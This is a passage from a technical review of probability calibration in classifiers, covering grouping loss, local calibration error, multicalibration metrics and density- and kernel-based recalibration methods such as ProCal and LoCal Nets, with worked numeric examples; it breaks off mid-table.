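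Nobody observes $p^*$, so the grouping loss can't be calculated directly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound instead. They take the $n$ cases with about the same forecast, divide them into regions, and compare the frequency $\hat\mu_j$ in each region with the overall frequency $\hat c$:

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,(\hat\mu_j-\hat c)^2.$$

If the inputs with a forecast of 0.7 split into two halves with true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the bound is 0.01. It does not capture any variation within each half.

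Chance differences between regions make this sum too large, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\hat\mu_j(1-\hat\mu_j)}{n_j-1} - \frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose 200 labels have a confidence of 0.9. In a rare region 14 of 20 are right, and elsewhere 162 of 180 are. The raw estimate of the grouping loss is 0.0036, and subtracting a correction of 0.0010 leaves 0.0026. The correction divides by $n_j - 1$, so it is undefined for a region with a single case. In simulations, the estimate failed once some regions had fewer than two cases, and a suggested target is about a dozen per region. A further term is subtracted because merging slightly different forecasts into one bin would otherwise inflate the estimate.

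Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose the regions by fitting a decision tree, which splits cases on one feature at a time, to the network's penultimate layer. They fit the tree on one half of the labelled cases and measure the frequencies on the other half. If they used the same cases for both steps, the tree would pick out regions that had unusual outcomes by chance.

They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 30,000 images of ImageNet objects rendered as paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other forms. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, even after recalibration. For example, the recalibrated ConvNeXt was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. They also tested BART, a language model, on questions from Yahoo Answers. It had grouping loss on five topics absent from its training,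 but they detected none on the five it had trained on.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss, but Xiong and colleagues found proximity bias in most of the models they tested. These findings may be compatible because grouping loss squares the errors. If two equal groups receive the same forecast and differ in accuracy by 5 points, each group's accuracy is 2.5 points from their average, and the grouping loss is only 0.0006. The decision tree may also have split the photographs in ways unrelated to proximity.

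Because the grouping loss squares errors, it can hide large ones in rare regions. An error of 20 percentage points in 0.2% of cases adds only about 0.00008 to the loss. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is a reason to reject a model, but a low value isn't enough to accept it.

A small grouping loss can matter a great deal for decisions. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold $t$, and a calibrated model gives a group of patients a forecast $c$ below $t$. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that if the grouping loss in that group is $G$, treating all of them alike costs on average at least

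$$U\,\max\{0,\;G - c(t-c)\},$$

where $U$ sets the scale of the stakes. With a forecast of 12% for everyone and a threshold of 15%, the bound is $0.0040\,U$, so the shared forecast must lead to some wrong decisions. With a threshold of 20%, the bound is 0, although patients with the rare form have a risk of 50% and still go untreated. The variance alone can't rule out a serious mistake about a few patients.

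### Local calibration error

Fixed regions treat an input just inside a boundary quite differently from one just outside it. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, avoid boundaries in the feature space by giving more weight to closer neighbours. The local calibration error (LCE) at an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{LCE}_\gamma(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_{i} \big(\hat p_i - \mathbb{1}[\text{label } i \text{ is right}]\big)\,k_\gamma(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i} k_\gamma(x,x_i)}\right|,$$

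where the sums run over cases in the same confidence bin as $x$ and $\hat p_i$ is the confidence of label $i$. The kernel $k_\gamma$ is a weight that falls with distance, and its width $\gamma$ determines how quickly. The maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest LCE at any input.

Luo and colleagues use 15 confidence bins and measure distance between inputs using features from a separate image network, usually compressed from 2,048 numbers to between 2 and 50. They tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. In the model's best-calibrated bin, the average calibration error was 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411. They conclude that overconfident and underconfident inputs form separate clusters, whose errors cancel in the bin's average.

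Part of that difference could be noise. LCE takes absolute values, so chance errors raise it just as they raise the ECE of a small group. Noise can also produce clusters of high LCE on a map, because estimates for neighbouring inputs use mostly the same cases and so have similar chance errors. A developer can check by simulating outcomes from the model's probabilities and calculating LCE again. If the clusters are real, LCE should be clearly higher on the actual outcomes than on the simulated ones.

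The kernel width largely determines MLCE. A very narrow kernel compares each case only with itself, so one confident mistake is enough to bring MLCE close to 1. A very wide kernel treats all inputs as one region, and MLCE becomes the largest error of any confidence bin. Luo and colleagues plotted MLCE against the width for ResNet-50 and chose values between these extremes. An MLCE reported without its width and features therefore can't be compared with another.

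### Choosing the kernel width

Barbera and colleagues extend LCE to all the predicted classes and divide its possible sources into three. With $n$ cases, $C$ classes and weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to 1 for each input $i$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{LCE} \le \varepsilon + \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{\log(2nC/\delta)}{2\,n_i^{\text{eff}}}} + \frac{L}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_j)-\phi(x_i)\|_1,$$

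$$n_i^{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the model's probabilities and local frequencies in a large separate data set. The second term is noise, which depends on the effective sample size. The third term is the bias from using inputs with different features $\phi(x_j)$, and $L$ limits how fast the probabilities can change with the features.

If a kernel gives equal weight to 20 cases and none to the rest, the effective sample size is 20. Widening the kernel raises that number by adding cases that are less like $x$. Suppose 1,000 labels have a confidence of 0.9. The 20 in a rare region are right 70% of the time, and the other 980 are right 90% of the time. The kernel gives each case in the region a weight of 1, and the table shows the effect of increasing the weight on each of the others.

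| Weight on each outside case | Effective sample size | Region's share of the weight | Expected gap at the region | Standard error if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 20 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.01 | 44 | 67% | 13 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 467 | 17% | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

With a weight of 0.01, the gap is still about three standard errors, so the region is almost as easy to detect, but the estimate understates the region's error by a third. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate looks precise, with an effective sample size of 467, but it is badly wrong because 83% of the weight comes from inputs outside the region.

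The bound of Barbera and colleagues explains this trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing the width. For 10,000 cases, two classes and 95% confidence, its noise term alone exceeds 1 when every effective sample size is 20.

A kernel width that suits dense areas will usually be wrong for sparse ones. A rare input has only a few close neighbours, where an input in a dense area may have thousands, so more distant cases make up much of the rare input's average. Barbera and colleagues acknowledge that kernel estimates have more bias in low-density areas and near the edges of the data. If most patients are under 70, for instance, nearly all the neighbours of an 85-year-old are younger, so the LCE at 85 partly measures calibration for people in their seventies. Barbera and colleagues suggest adaptive kernels as future work, but a kernel that widens in sparse areas would reduce the noise there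 only by including even more distant patients.

Luo and colleagues' theorem also depends on the input with the least data around it. The sample size needed to guarantee an accurate LCE everywhere grows as $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest average kernel weight around any input. Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the required sample by 16.

The maximum (MLCE) is especially sensitive to such inputs because one neighbourhood with few cases can determine it. On a set of tissue images, Barbera and colleagues' correction, LoCal Nets, reached an average LCE of 0.014, but its MLCE was 0.73. Some of the difference arises because their formula divides the average, but not the maximum, by the number of classes.

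### The Kuiper-based metric

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how far a model is from this goal. The score needs a list of groups but no confidence bins or kernel.

For a group $k$ with $n_k$ cases, they sort the cases by forecast and add up the differences between outcomes and forecasts:

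$$C_j^k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{m=1}^{j}(y_m-f_m), \qquad D_k = \max_j C_j^k - \min_j C_j^k,$$

with $C_0^k = 0$. The result $D_k$, known as the Kuiper metric, is the largest total error over any range of forecasts, divided by the size of the group. Overconfidence at high forecasts therefore can't cancel underconfidence at low ones. Errors at the same forecast can still cancel if they come from different kinds of input within the group.

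Small groups have larger chance errors, so Guy and colleagues divide each $D_k$ by the standard error that a calibrated model would have in that group:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{m} f_m(1-f_m)}, \qquad M = \max_k \frac{D_k\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}.$$

Group 0 is the whole population, and the factor $\sigma_0$ puts $M$ on the same scale as the population's own Kuiper metric.

Users can supply the groups or generate them at random. The random procedure picks a feature, splits the cases at the median of its distinct values, and repeats on one side until few cases remain. It saves every group along the way, so the groups range from half the population down to about 10 cases.

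### The dispute over noise weighting

Guy and colleagues tested the weighting on two data sets, with up to 1,000 random groups of at least 10 members each. They used the 2019 American Community Survey to predict whether households in Orange County, California had a tablet, a laptop or a smartphone. They used data from the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, to predict which of 80,796 people on a veterans' charity's mailing list were "star donors". They combined three kinds of model with five corrections or none, which gave 72 results. For each, they calculated $M$ and the unweighted maximum of $D_k$.

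The unweighted maximum lay between 0.23 and 0.61 in all 72 results, even though the Kuiper metric for the whole population ranged from less than 0.005 to 0.41. The unweighted maximum sometimes rose when calibration improved. For tablets across California, recalibrating a model built from decision trees reduced the population's Kuiper metric from 0.057 to 0.004 and $M$ from 0.057 to 0.017, but the unweighted maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53. The same correction on the KDD Cup data reduced $M$ from 0.090 to 0.015, while the unweighted maximum rose from 0.39 to 0.42. Guy and colleagues call the unweighted version "completely useless" because it mainly reflects noise in the smallest groups.

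Their figures mostly support this. In the California example, the group with a Kuiper metric of 0.53 would have averaged 0.19 under a calibrated model. An average that high implies an effective sample size of at most 18. A value nearly three times the average would be surprising in a group chosen beforehand, but 0.53 was the largest value among up to 1,000 groups. It could still include some real miscalibration, and only new cases from that group could show whether it does.

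For fairness comparisons, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) also calls for metrics that don't make small groups look worse just because of their size. Dividing by the noise level stops small groups from dominating, but $M$ no longer measures how large a group's error is.

The weighting makes $M$ less sensitive to errors in rare regions. Suppose 10,000 cases all have a forecast of 0.9, and a region with 20 of them has an error of 20 percentage points. The region's standard error is 0.067, compared with 0.003 for the population, so it contributes only about 0.009 to $M$. An error of one percentage point across the whole population contributes 0.010 and would hide it. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting tends to suppress large errors in small groups, and that $M$ reflects such errors mainly once the population as a whole is well calibrated.

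Collecting more random cases doesn't make the region stand out more. If forecasts are similar everywhere, $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is the square root of the region's share of cases, so a share of 0.2% gives 0.045 at any sample size. Deliberately labelling more cases from the region does help. With 864 cases from the region, 9,136 from elsewhere and sampling weights for the overall estimate, the same 20-point error would contribute about 0.06.

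The noise-weighted maximum works well for deciding which group to investigate first, provided one accounts for the number of groups searched. In Orange County, the population's Kuiper metric after recalibration was 0.0138, about what a calibrated model would produce. $M$ was 0.041, or 4.5 times $\sigma_0$, and pointed to a group defined by language, the householders' sexes and several survey variables. By a rough calculation, the largest value among 1,000 independent groups would typically be about 3.8 times $\sigma_0$ even if the model were calibrated in all of them. So 4.5 is moderate evidence of miscalibration, and somewhat stronger because the groups overlap.

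To judge harm, a developer needs the group's unweighted error, the interval around that error, and the number of cases in the group. An error of 20 points can be dangerous for the group's patients whether they make up 0.2% or 20% of the population. If the interval runs from 2 to 44 points, a weighted score of 0.009 hides both the possible harm and the uncertainty about it.

### Log loss and Brier score within a region

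Log loss or the Brier score is usually better than a calibration metric for choosing between two candidate forecasts for a region. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, argue that ECE with fixed bins can rank corrections wrongly when the corrections differ between regions, and that it unfairly favors a method that fits its correction in the same bins used for evaluation. Their own correction does well on log loss and the Brier score, which gives them a reason to favor those scores, but a simple example supports their argument.

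In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the risk is 10% for the common form and 50% for the rare one. One model predicts 12% for everyone and has an ECE of 0. Another predicts 11% for the common form and 45% for the rare one, and has an ECE of 0.012. The first model is better by ECE, but its avoidable Brier loss is 0.0076, compared with 0.0002 for the second.

Averaged over the whole population, these scores give a rare region as little weight as ECE does, so the comparison should use only cases from the region. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.70, and the labels in the region are right 70% of the time. The change would lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. With 20 new cases, the standard error of that difference is also about 0.04, so the test could easily favor 0.90. The developer needs about 80 cases before the expected improvement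 reaches 1.96 standard errors.

Log loss needs a similar number of cases here, but its heavy penalty for confident mistakes matters more in a small sample. A wrong label given a confidence of 0.999 adds 0.35 to the average log loss of 20 cases but only 0.05 to their Brier score. The Brier score is therefore safer if one mislabelled case shouldn't decide the comparison.

Neither score can show by itself that a region is well calibrated. A forecast equal to the event's true probability has an average Brier score of 0.25 when that probability is 50% and about 0.02 when it is 98%, so a higher score in one region may only mean that outcomes there are less predictable. The developer still has to compare a forecast of 0.90 with the observed frequency in a region to find out whether it is right there.

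## One correction shared by all inputs, and corrections that depend on density

The four standard recalibration methods use only the model's scores, so they can't distinguish a rare input from a common one with the same score.

### Scaling and binning

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, turns a score $s$ into a probability with a logistic curve:

$$h(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

The developer picks the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Changing $a$ makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, and changing $b$ moves them all up or down.

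Temperature scaling has only one parameter. A classifier with $C$ classes computes a score $z_c$ for each class, and temperature scaling divides every score by the same temperature $T$ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$h_c(z)=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found temperature scaling "surprisingly effective" on most of their image and document data sets.

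Histogram binning gives every score in a bin the outcome frequency observed there, without assuming any curve. Isotonic regression also produces steps, but the data determine where each step begins, and a higher score can never get a lower probability. If five cases, in order of increasing score, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the method merges the second and third because they are in the wrong order. The corrected probabilities are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the top step gives a probability of 100% based on two cases.

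| Method | Numbers to fit | Fitted by minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 2 ($a$ and $b$) | Log loss |
| Temperature scaling | 1 ($T$) | Log loss |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Squared error in each bin |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step, with the number of steps set by the data | Squared error, with no step lower than the one before |

### Why a precise fit can miss a rare region

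Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted label a confidence of 0.95 on each of 10,000 calibration cases. It is right on 90% of the 9,980 ordinary cases, but on only 14 of the 20 cases from a rare region. Overall, 8,996 labels are right. The best temperature turns 0.95 into 0.8996, so the log-odds of 0.95, divided by $T$, must equal the log-odds of 0.8996:

$$T=\frac{2.944}{2.193}\approx 1.343.$$

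The temperature estimate is precise, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the corrected confidence has a 95% margin of 0.6 percentage points. But the model is still overconfident by 20 percentage points in the rare region. Leaving out the 20 rare cases would change the temperature from 1.343 to 1.340, much less than the standard error.

The equations for Platt scaling show why the rare cases have so little influence. At the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimise log loss, both derivatives are zero, which gives

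$$\sum_i \big(h(s_i)-y_i\big)=0, \qquad \sum_i s_i\big(h(s_i)-y_i\big)=0.$$

Both sums run over the whole calibration set. If all the scores are equal, the equations require only that the errors add up to zero. Overconfidence of 20 points in 0.2% of cases then balances underconfidence of 0.04 points in the rest.

More flexible curves don't solve this problem. Every case in the example has the same score, so histogram binning and isotonic regression also return 0.90 for all of them. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) call this situation "same-score, different-reliability" in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*.

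A more flexible correction can help if the rare cases receive scores that ordinary cases do not. Suppose the model gives the 20 rare cases a confidence of 0.70 and is right on half of them. The ordinary cases determine a temperature of 1.34, which lowers 0.70 only to 0.65. Histogram binning could give the rare cases a separate bin and would then be right on average. However, a frequency of 50% from 20 cases has a standard error of 11 points, so the corrected probability could easily be further from the truth than 0.65 is.

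### ProCal's density-ratio version

Xiong and colleagues found in a study of 504 models that temperature scaling left proximity bias largely unchanged. They propose a correction called ProCal, which uses the model's confidence $p$ and the input's proximity $d$ to estimate how often predicted labels with those values are right.

One version applies Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of all labels that are right, and let $g_1(p,d)$ and $g_0(p,d)$ be the densities of confidence and proximity among right and wrong labels. Then

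$$P(\text{right}\mid p,d)=\frac{\pi\,g_1(p,d)}{\pi\,g_1(p,d)+(1-\pi)\,g_0(p,d)}.$$

Take the earlier example of two equally large groups with a confidence of 0.7 throughout, where the model is right on 50% of low-proximity inputs and 90% of high-proximity ones ($\pi=0.7$). Low-proximity inputs make up 36% of the right labels (0.25/0.70) and 83% of the wrong ones (0.25/0.30). For a low-proximity input, the formula gives

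$$\frac{0.7\times 0.357}{0.7\times 0.357+0.3\times 0.833}=0.5,$$

which is correct. Temperature scaling would leave both groups at 0.7.

Xiong and colleagues estimate the two densities by placing a small bell curve on each calibration case and adding the curves up. This takes far fewer cases than estimating a density over all of a network's features, because there are only two dimensions, confidence and proximity. The width of the bell curves depends on the number of cases and how widely they are spread. With 20,000 right labels, it is about 15% of the standard deviation. The width is the same everywhere, so where cases are sparse, the estimate may depend on just a few of them.

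### The bin-mean-shift version

The density estimates work less well if an earlier correction has already reduced the confidences to a few distinct values. For those cases, Xiong and colleagues sort inputs into two-dimensional bins by confidence and proximity. If a bin has accuracy $A$ and mean confidence $F$, each confidence in it becomes

$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\hat P+\lambda(A-F).$$

This method shifts all the confidences in a bin by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them, whereas histogram binning would replace them all with the bin's accuracy $A$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the fraction of the observed gap to correct. Xiong and colleagues use $\lambda=0.5$ in all their experiments because bins with few cases give noisy estimates. If a bin has 20 cases, a mean confidence of 0.90 and 14 correct labels, the correction lowers the mean confidence to 0.80.

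Whether half a correction is better than a full one depends on the noise. If the true gap is $e$ and its estimate has standard error $\sigma$, the expected squared error after the shift is

$$\lambda^2\sigma^2+(1-\lambda)^2e^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the expected squared error is lower than with a full correction whenever the true gap is less than about 1.7 standard errors. That makes 0.5 a reasonable choice for small bins, but a bin with thousands of cases and a 5-point gap would still be off by about 2.5 points after the correction.

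Xiong and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the shift lowers a two-class model's Brier score by the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence in the bins. The proof uses $\lambda=1$. For other values, the same algebra multiplies the reduction by $\lambda(2-\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0.5$ gives three quarters of it. The guarantee applies to bins and doesn't cover separate regions that share a bin.

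### Results on iNaturalist

Xiong and colleagues tested ProCal on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species have far fewer images than others. They used 50,000 images for calibration and 50,000 for evaluation. PIECE is the version of ECE that groups cases by both confidence and proximity. The table gives ECE and PIECE in percentage points.

| Starting point | ECE before ProCal | ECE after | PIECE before ProCal | PIECE after |
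|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 4.85 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 1.51 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.03 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
| Multi-isotonic regression | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Multi-isotonic regression extends isotonic regression to many classes while preserving their ranking. ProCal did not improve the method's PIECE, perhaps because little measurable error was left. With 50,000 images in 150 cells, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a PIECE of about 1.3 if its predicted labels were right 90% of the time in every cell. All three final scores are close to that level.

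Xiong and colleagues left histogram binning and ordinary isotonic regression out of this test because both were unstable for classes with few images, so the test provides no evidence that ProCal can repair either method on those classes. Photographs of rare species are also not necessarily rare inputs.

On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few training images for many classes, ProCal again reduced PIECE for raw confidence, from 7.92 to 3.98. Applied after temperature scaling, ProCal did not reduce PIECE (3.84 without it and 3.85 with it). The evaluation set had only 5,000 images, or about 33 per cell, so noise alone would produce a PIECE of roughly this size.

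Adding ProCal helped most clearly when the corrections were fitted on photographs and tested on sketches. Multi-isotonic regression alone had an ECE of 0.28 on the sketches but a PIECE of 4.24, so large errors at different proximities were cancelling out in the ECE. Adding ProCal lowered PIECE to 2.73 but raised ECE to 1.22.

PIECE is a favourable test for ProCal because both group inputs by confidence and proximity. When overconfident and underconfident predictions fall in the same group, their errors can cancel out, so PIECE can't detect them and ProCal can't correct them.

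### Temperatures that rise with distance

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, gives each input its own temperature:

$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\,s_l(x).$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training case, measured in layer $l$. The developer fits the weights on held-out data by minimising squared error, and can then apply another recalibration method. Suppose there is one layer, with $w_0=1$ and $w_1=0.5$, and a two-class model gives each of two inputs a confidence of 0.95. The first input is at a distance of 0.2, so its temperature is 1.1 and its confidence falls to 0.94. The second is at a distance of 1, so its temperature is 1.5 and its confidence falls to 0.88.

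Tomani and colleagues allow only positive weights, since a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. This rule protects against one kind of overfitting, but it means that greater distance can only lower confidence, so the method can't use distance to correct underconfidence in sparse regions.

They tested 12 image classifiers on ordinary images and on increasingly corrupted ones. Adding the method to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for most models. The reduction was large for some, such as a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100 (from 11.54 to 6.49 points), and negligible for others, such as Xception on ImageNet (from 8.81 to 8.79). In one case where they added the method to a more flexible recalibration method, ECE rose from 11.02 to 15.01.

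Most of the improvement came from corrupted images, while ECE on ordinary images changed little. The experiments therefore support using distance to lower confidence when inputs change, but they didn't measure calibration in rare regions of the original data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) also uses similarity to calibration cases, to separate predictions that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses density to adjust the temperature in systems that detect objects around a self-driving car. It limits the adjustment so that an extreme density can't cause an extreme correction.

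Their experiments also compare the value of density with the value of knowing the type of object. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, of a camera-based detector on deliberately degraded data, with every type of object weighted equally, however rare.

| Correction | One for all types | One for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Temperature scaling with density | 11.4 | 9.7 |
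| Isotonic regression | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 10.8 | 7.2 |

Adding density helped in every comparison, but fitting a separate correction for each type of object helped more. For a detector that used laser scans, adding density to a shared isotonic correction reduced the error from 15.7 to 10.0, while separate isotonic corrections without density reduced it to 7.1. When there is enough data to fit separate corrections, an object's type can matter more than how unusual it looks.

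### The six-region counterexample

Barbera and colleagues object that density doesn't identify a region. They construct a two-class example with six regions, and the model gives a single forecast within each region.

| Region | Density | Forecast | True frequency | After correction by density and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
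| C | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Regions B and C have the same density and the same forecast, so any correction that uses only these two numbers must treat them alike. If the regions contain $b$ and $c$ cases, Bayes' rule gives both of them

$$\frac{0.55\,b+0.65\,c}{b+c}.$$

If B and C have equally many cases, the shared correction leaves the forecast at 0.60, so the model is still overconfident by 5 points in B and underconfident by 5 points in C. If B has 300 cases and C has 100, both forecasts become 0.575, which halves the error in B but increases the error in C from 5 points to 7.5.

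The correction fixes only the two dense regions. Histogram binning would have fixed those without using density, because no other region shares their forecasts. PIECE is now zero even though errors remain in all four sparse regions. Barbera and colleagues suggest that narrower bins can reduce such problems, though they require more data. But no bin width can separate B from C, because their densities and forecasts are identical.

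Local calibration, which requires forecasts to match the frequencies among nearby inputs, is a stronger condition than having no proximity bias. Barbera and colleagues prove that if a model is locally calibrated to within $\varepsilon$, then groups with the same confidence but different densities differ in their outcome frequencies by at most $2\varepsilon$, plus sampling noise. The six regions show that a model can have no proximity bias without being locally calibrated, because it can still be wrong in every sparse region.

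The example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens in real data. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues found opposite errors in the recalibrated ConvNeXt, which makes it a practical concern.

### When density is enough

Correcting by density removes the average error of sparse regions that share a confidence level. This helps more when their errors are similar. For example, a model might be overconfident by 5 points on average across many sparse regions, with a standard deviation of 2 points between regions. Subtracting 5 points from its confidence in all of them reduces the root mean square error from 5.4 points to 2. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same correction reduces it only from 11.2 points to 10. In both cases, a sparse region that was well calibrated becomes underconfident by 5 points.

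ProCal therefore does reduce proximity bias on average. When a developer has no labels from a particular sparse region, the average correction may be the best available guess, provided that forecasts in similarly sparse regions usually err in the same direction. Forecasts for that region may still be miscalibrated, however, and 20 labelled cases from it may be enough to show that the correction moved them in the wrong direction.

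To separate regions like B and C, a method has to use an input's location as well as its density. Wang and colleagues start with a shared correction such as temperature scaling and mix in the outcome frequencies among nearby calibration cases:

$$\hat p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{shared}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{local}}(x).$$

For each new input, Wang and colleagues choose the values of $\alpha$ and the number of neighbours that best predict the outcomes of nearby calibration cases. In a simulation with known probabilities, local frequencies alone had a lower average error than the network for inputs with a true probability between 0.35 and 0.65 (0.097 compared with 0.107), but a higher average error over all inputs (0.106 compared with 0.094). Wang and colleagues therefore use local frequencies to adjust the shared correction rather than replace it.

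They warn that local frequencies may also be unreliable in sparse regions. With 10,000 calibration cases, their default settings use 10 to 50 neighbours. If a rare region has 20 cases, a neighbourhood of 50 must include at least 30 from outside that region.

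## Borrowing from similar inputs

A region with 20 calibration cases gives only a rough estimate, so several methods add evidence from inputs that resemble the one in question. This helps if similar inputs have similar outcome probabilities and there are enough of them.

### Kernel recalibration

The developer first chooses a representation $\phi$, a list of numbers that describes each input. For photographs it usually comes from a late layer of a neural network, because distances between raw pixels mean little. Each calibration case then gets a weight that falls with its distance from the new input $x$, for example

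$$k(x,x_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the kernel width. The weighted share of correct labels,

$$r(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{label } i \text{ is right}]}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)},$$

estimates how often the model is right near $x$. The last step is to replace the model's confidence with $r(x)$, or to move it part of the way there.

Borrowing from similar inputs works well for an input with hundreds of close neighbours but is harder for an isolated one. Suppose an isolated input's nearest calibration case is at a distance of 0.6, the next 20 are all at 1.2, and the model was right on 18 of those 20.

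| Kernel width | Nearest case's share of the weight | Effective sample size | $r(x)$ if the model was right on the nearest case | $r(x)$ if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 8% | 20 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The narrowest kernel copies a single outcome. The widest gives a stable estimate, but 92% of that estimate comes from cases twice as far away, which may have little in common with $x$.

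The estimate also doesn't reflect how far away the evidence is. If the isolated input were 10 units further from all 21 cases, every weight would shrink by the same factor. The formula divides by the total weight, so $r(x)$ would stay the same.

Luo and colleagues introduced an early version, local recalibration (LoRe), which averages only over cases in the same confidence bin as $x$. They tested it on three data sets, measuring the worst calibration error in any bin of any sensitive group, such as neighbourhoods with the same largest racial group. LoRe halved this error on average, without using the group labels. In predicting neighbourhood crime rates, it reduced the error from 0.59 to 0.35, while separate histogram binning for each group reduced it only to 0.54. Much of the remaining error may be noise, since each test set had only 500 neighbourhoods.

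On ImageNet, LoRe had the lowest ECE of the methods compared (0.007), but its log loss was slightly worse than temperature scaling's (0.955 versus 0.948). Better agreement within confidence bins therefore didn't make the probabilities better overall.

### How LoCal Nets work

LoRe takes the representation as given. LoCal Nets, which Barbera and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, change it. A small network with one hidden layer takes the features of a trained classifier and produces two outputs, a new set of class probabilities $\hat p_i$ and a new representation of 50 numbers. In that new representation, a kernel average over neighbouring cases gives the local class frequencies $\hat\theta_i$. Training minimises

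$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat p_i,\hat\theta_i)+\lambda\,\ell(y_i,\hat\theta_i)\Big].$$

The first part is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the prediction and the local frequencies:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from forecasting with the second distribution when the first is true. If the model gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the neighbours' frequencies are 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.18. It falls to zero when they agree.

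The second part, $\ell$, is the log loss of the local frequencies on the true label. It is lower when a case's neighbours share its label, so minimizing it pulls cases with the same label together. Barbera and colleagues weight both parts equally ($\lambda=1$) and warn that $\ell$ can collapse a whole class to a single point if the kernel is too wide.

The kernel is needed only in training. Afterwards, the small network computes corrected probabilities without looking up any neighbours. For an isolated input, it therefore extrapolates from inputs that did have neighbours, rather than simply copying the nearest neighbour's outcome.

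### Results on three image collections

Barbera and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and TissueMNIST, a collection of microscope images in eight classes. For each CIFAR collection, they trained the classifier on 22,500 images, fitted the corrections on most of another 10,000 and tested on 22,500. For TissueMNIST, they used about 82,500 images each for training and testing, and 40,000 for calibration. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

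The table gives the average and maximum local calibration error (LCE and MLCE), which measure the gap between predictions and outcomes among similar inputs. K-Cal is an earlier kernel method that also learns its own representation, and the table includes a version of it trained with the LoCal Nets loss. Dirichlet calibration is related to temperature scaling but more flexible.

| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 maximum | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 maximum | TissueMNIST average | TissueMNIST maximum |
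|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCal Nets | 0.0079 | 0.628 | 0.0024 | 0.702 | 0.0144 | 0.729 |
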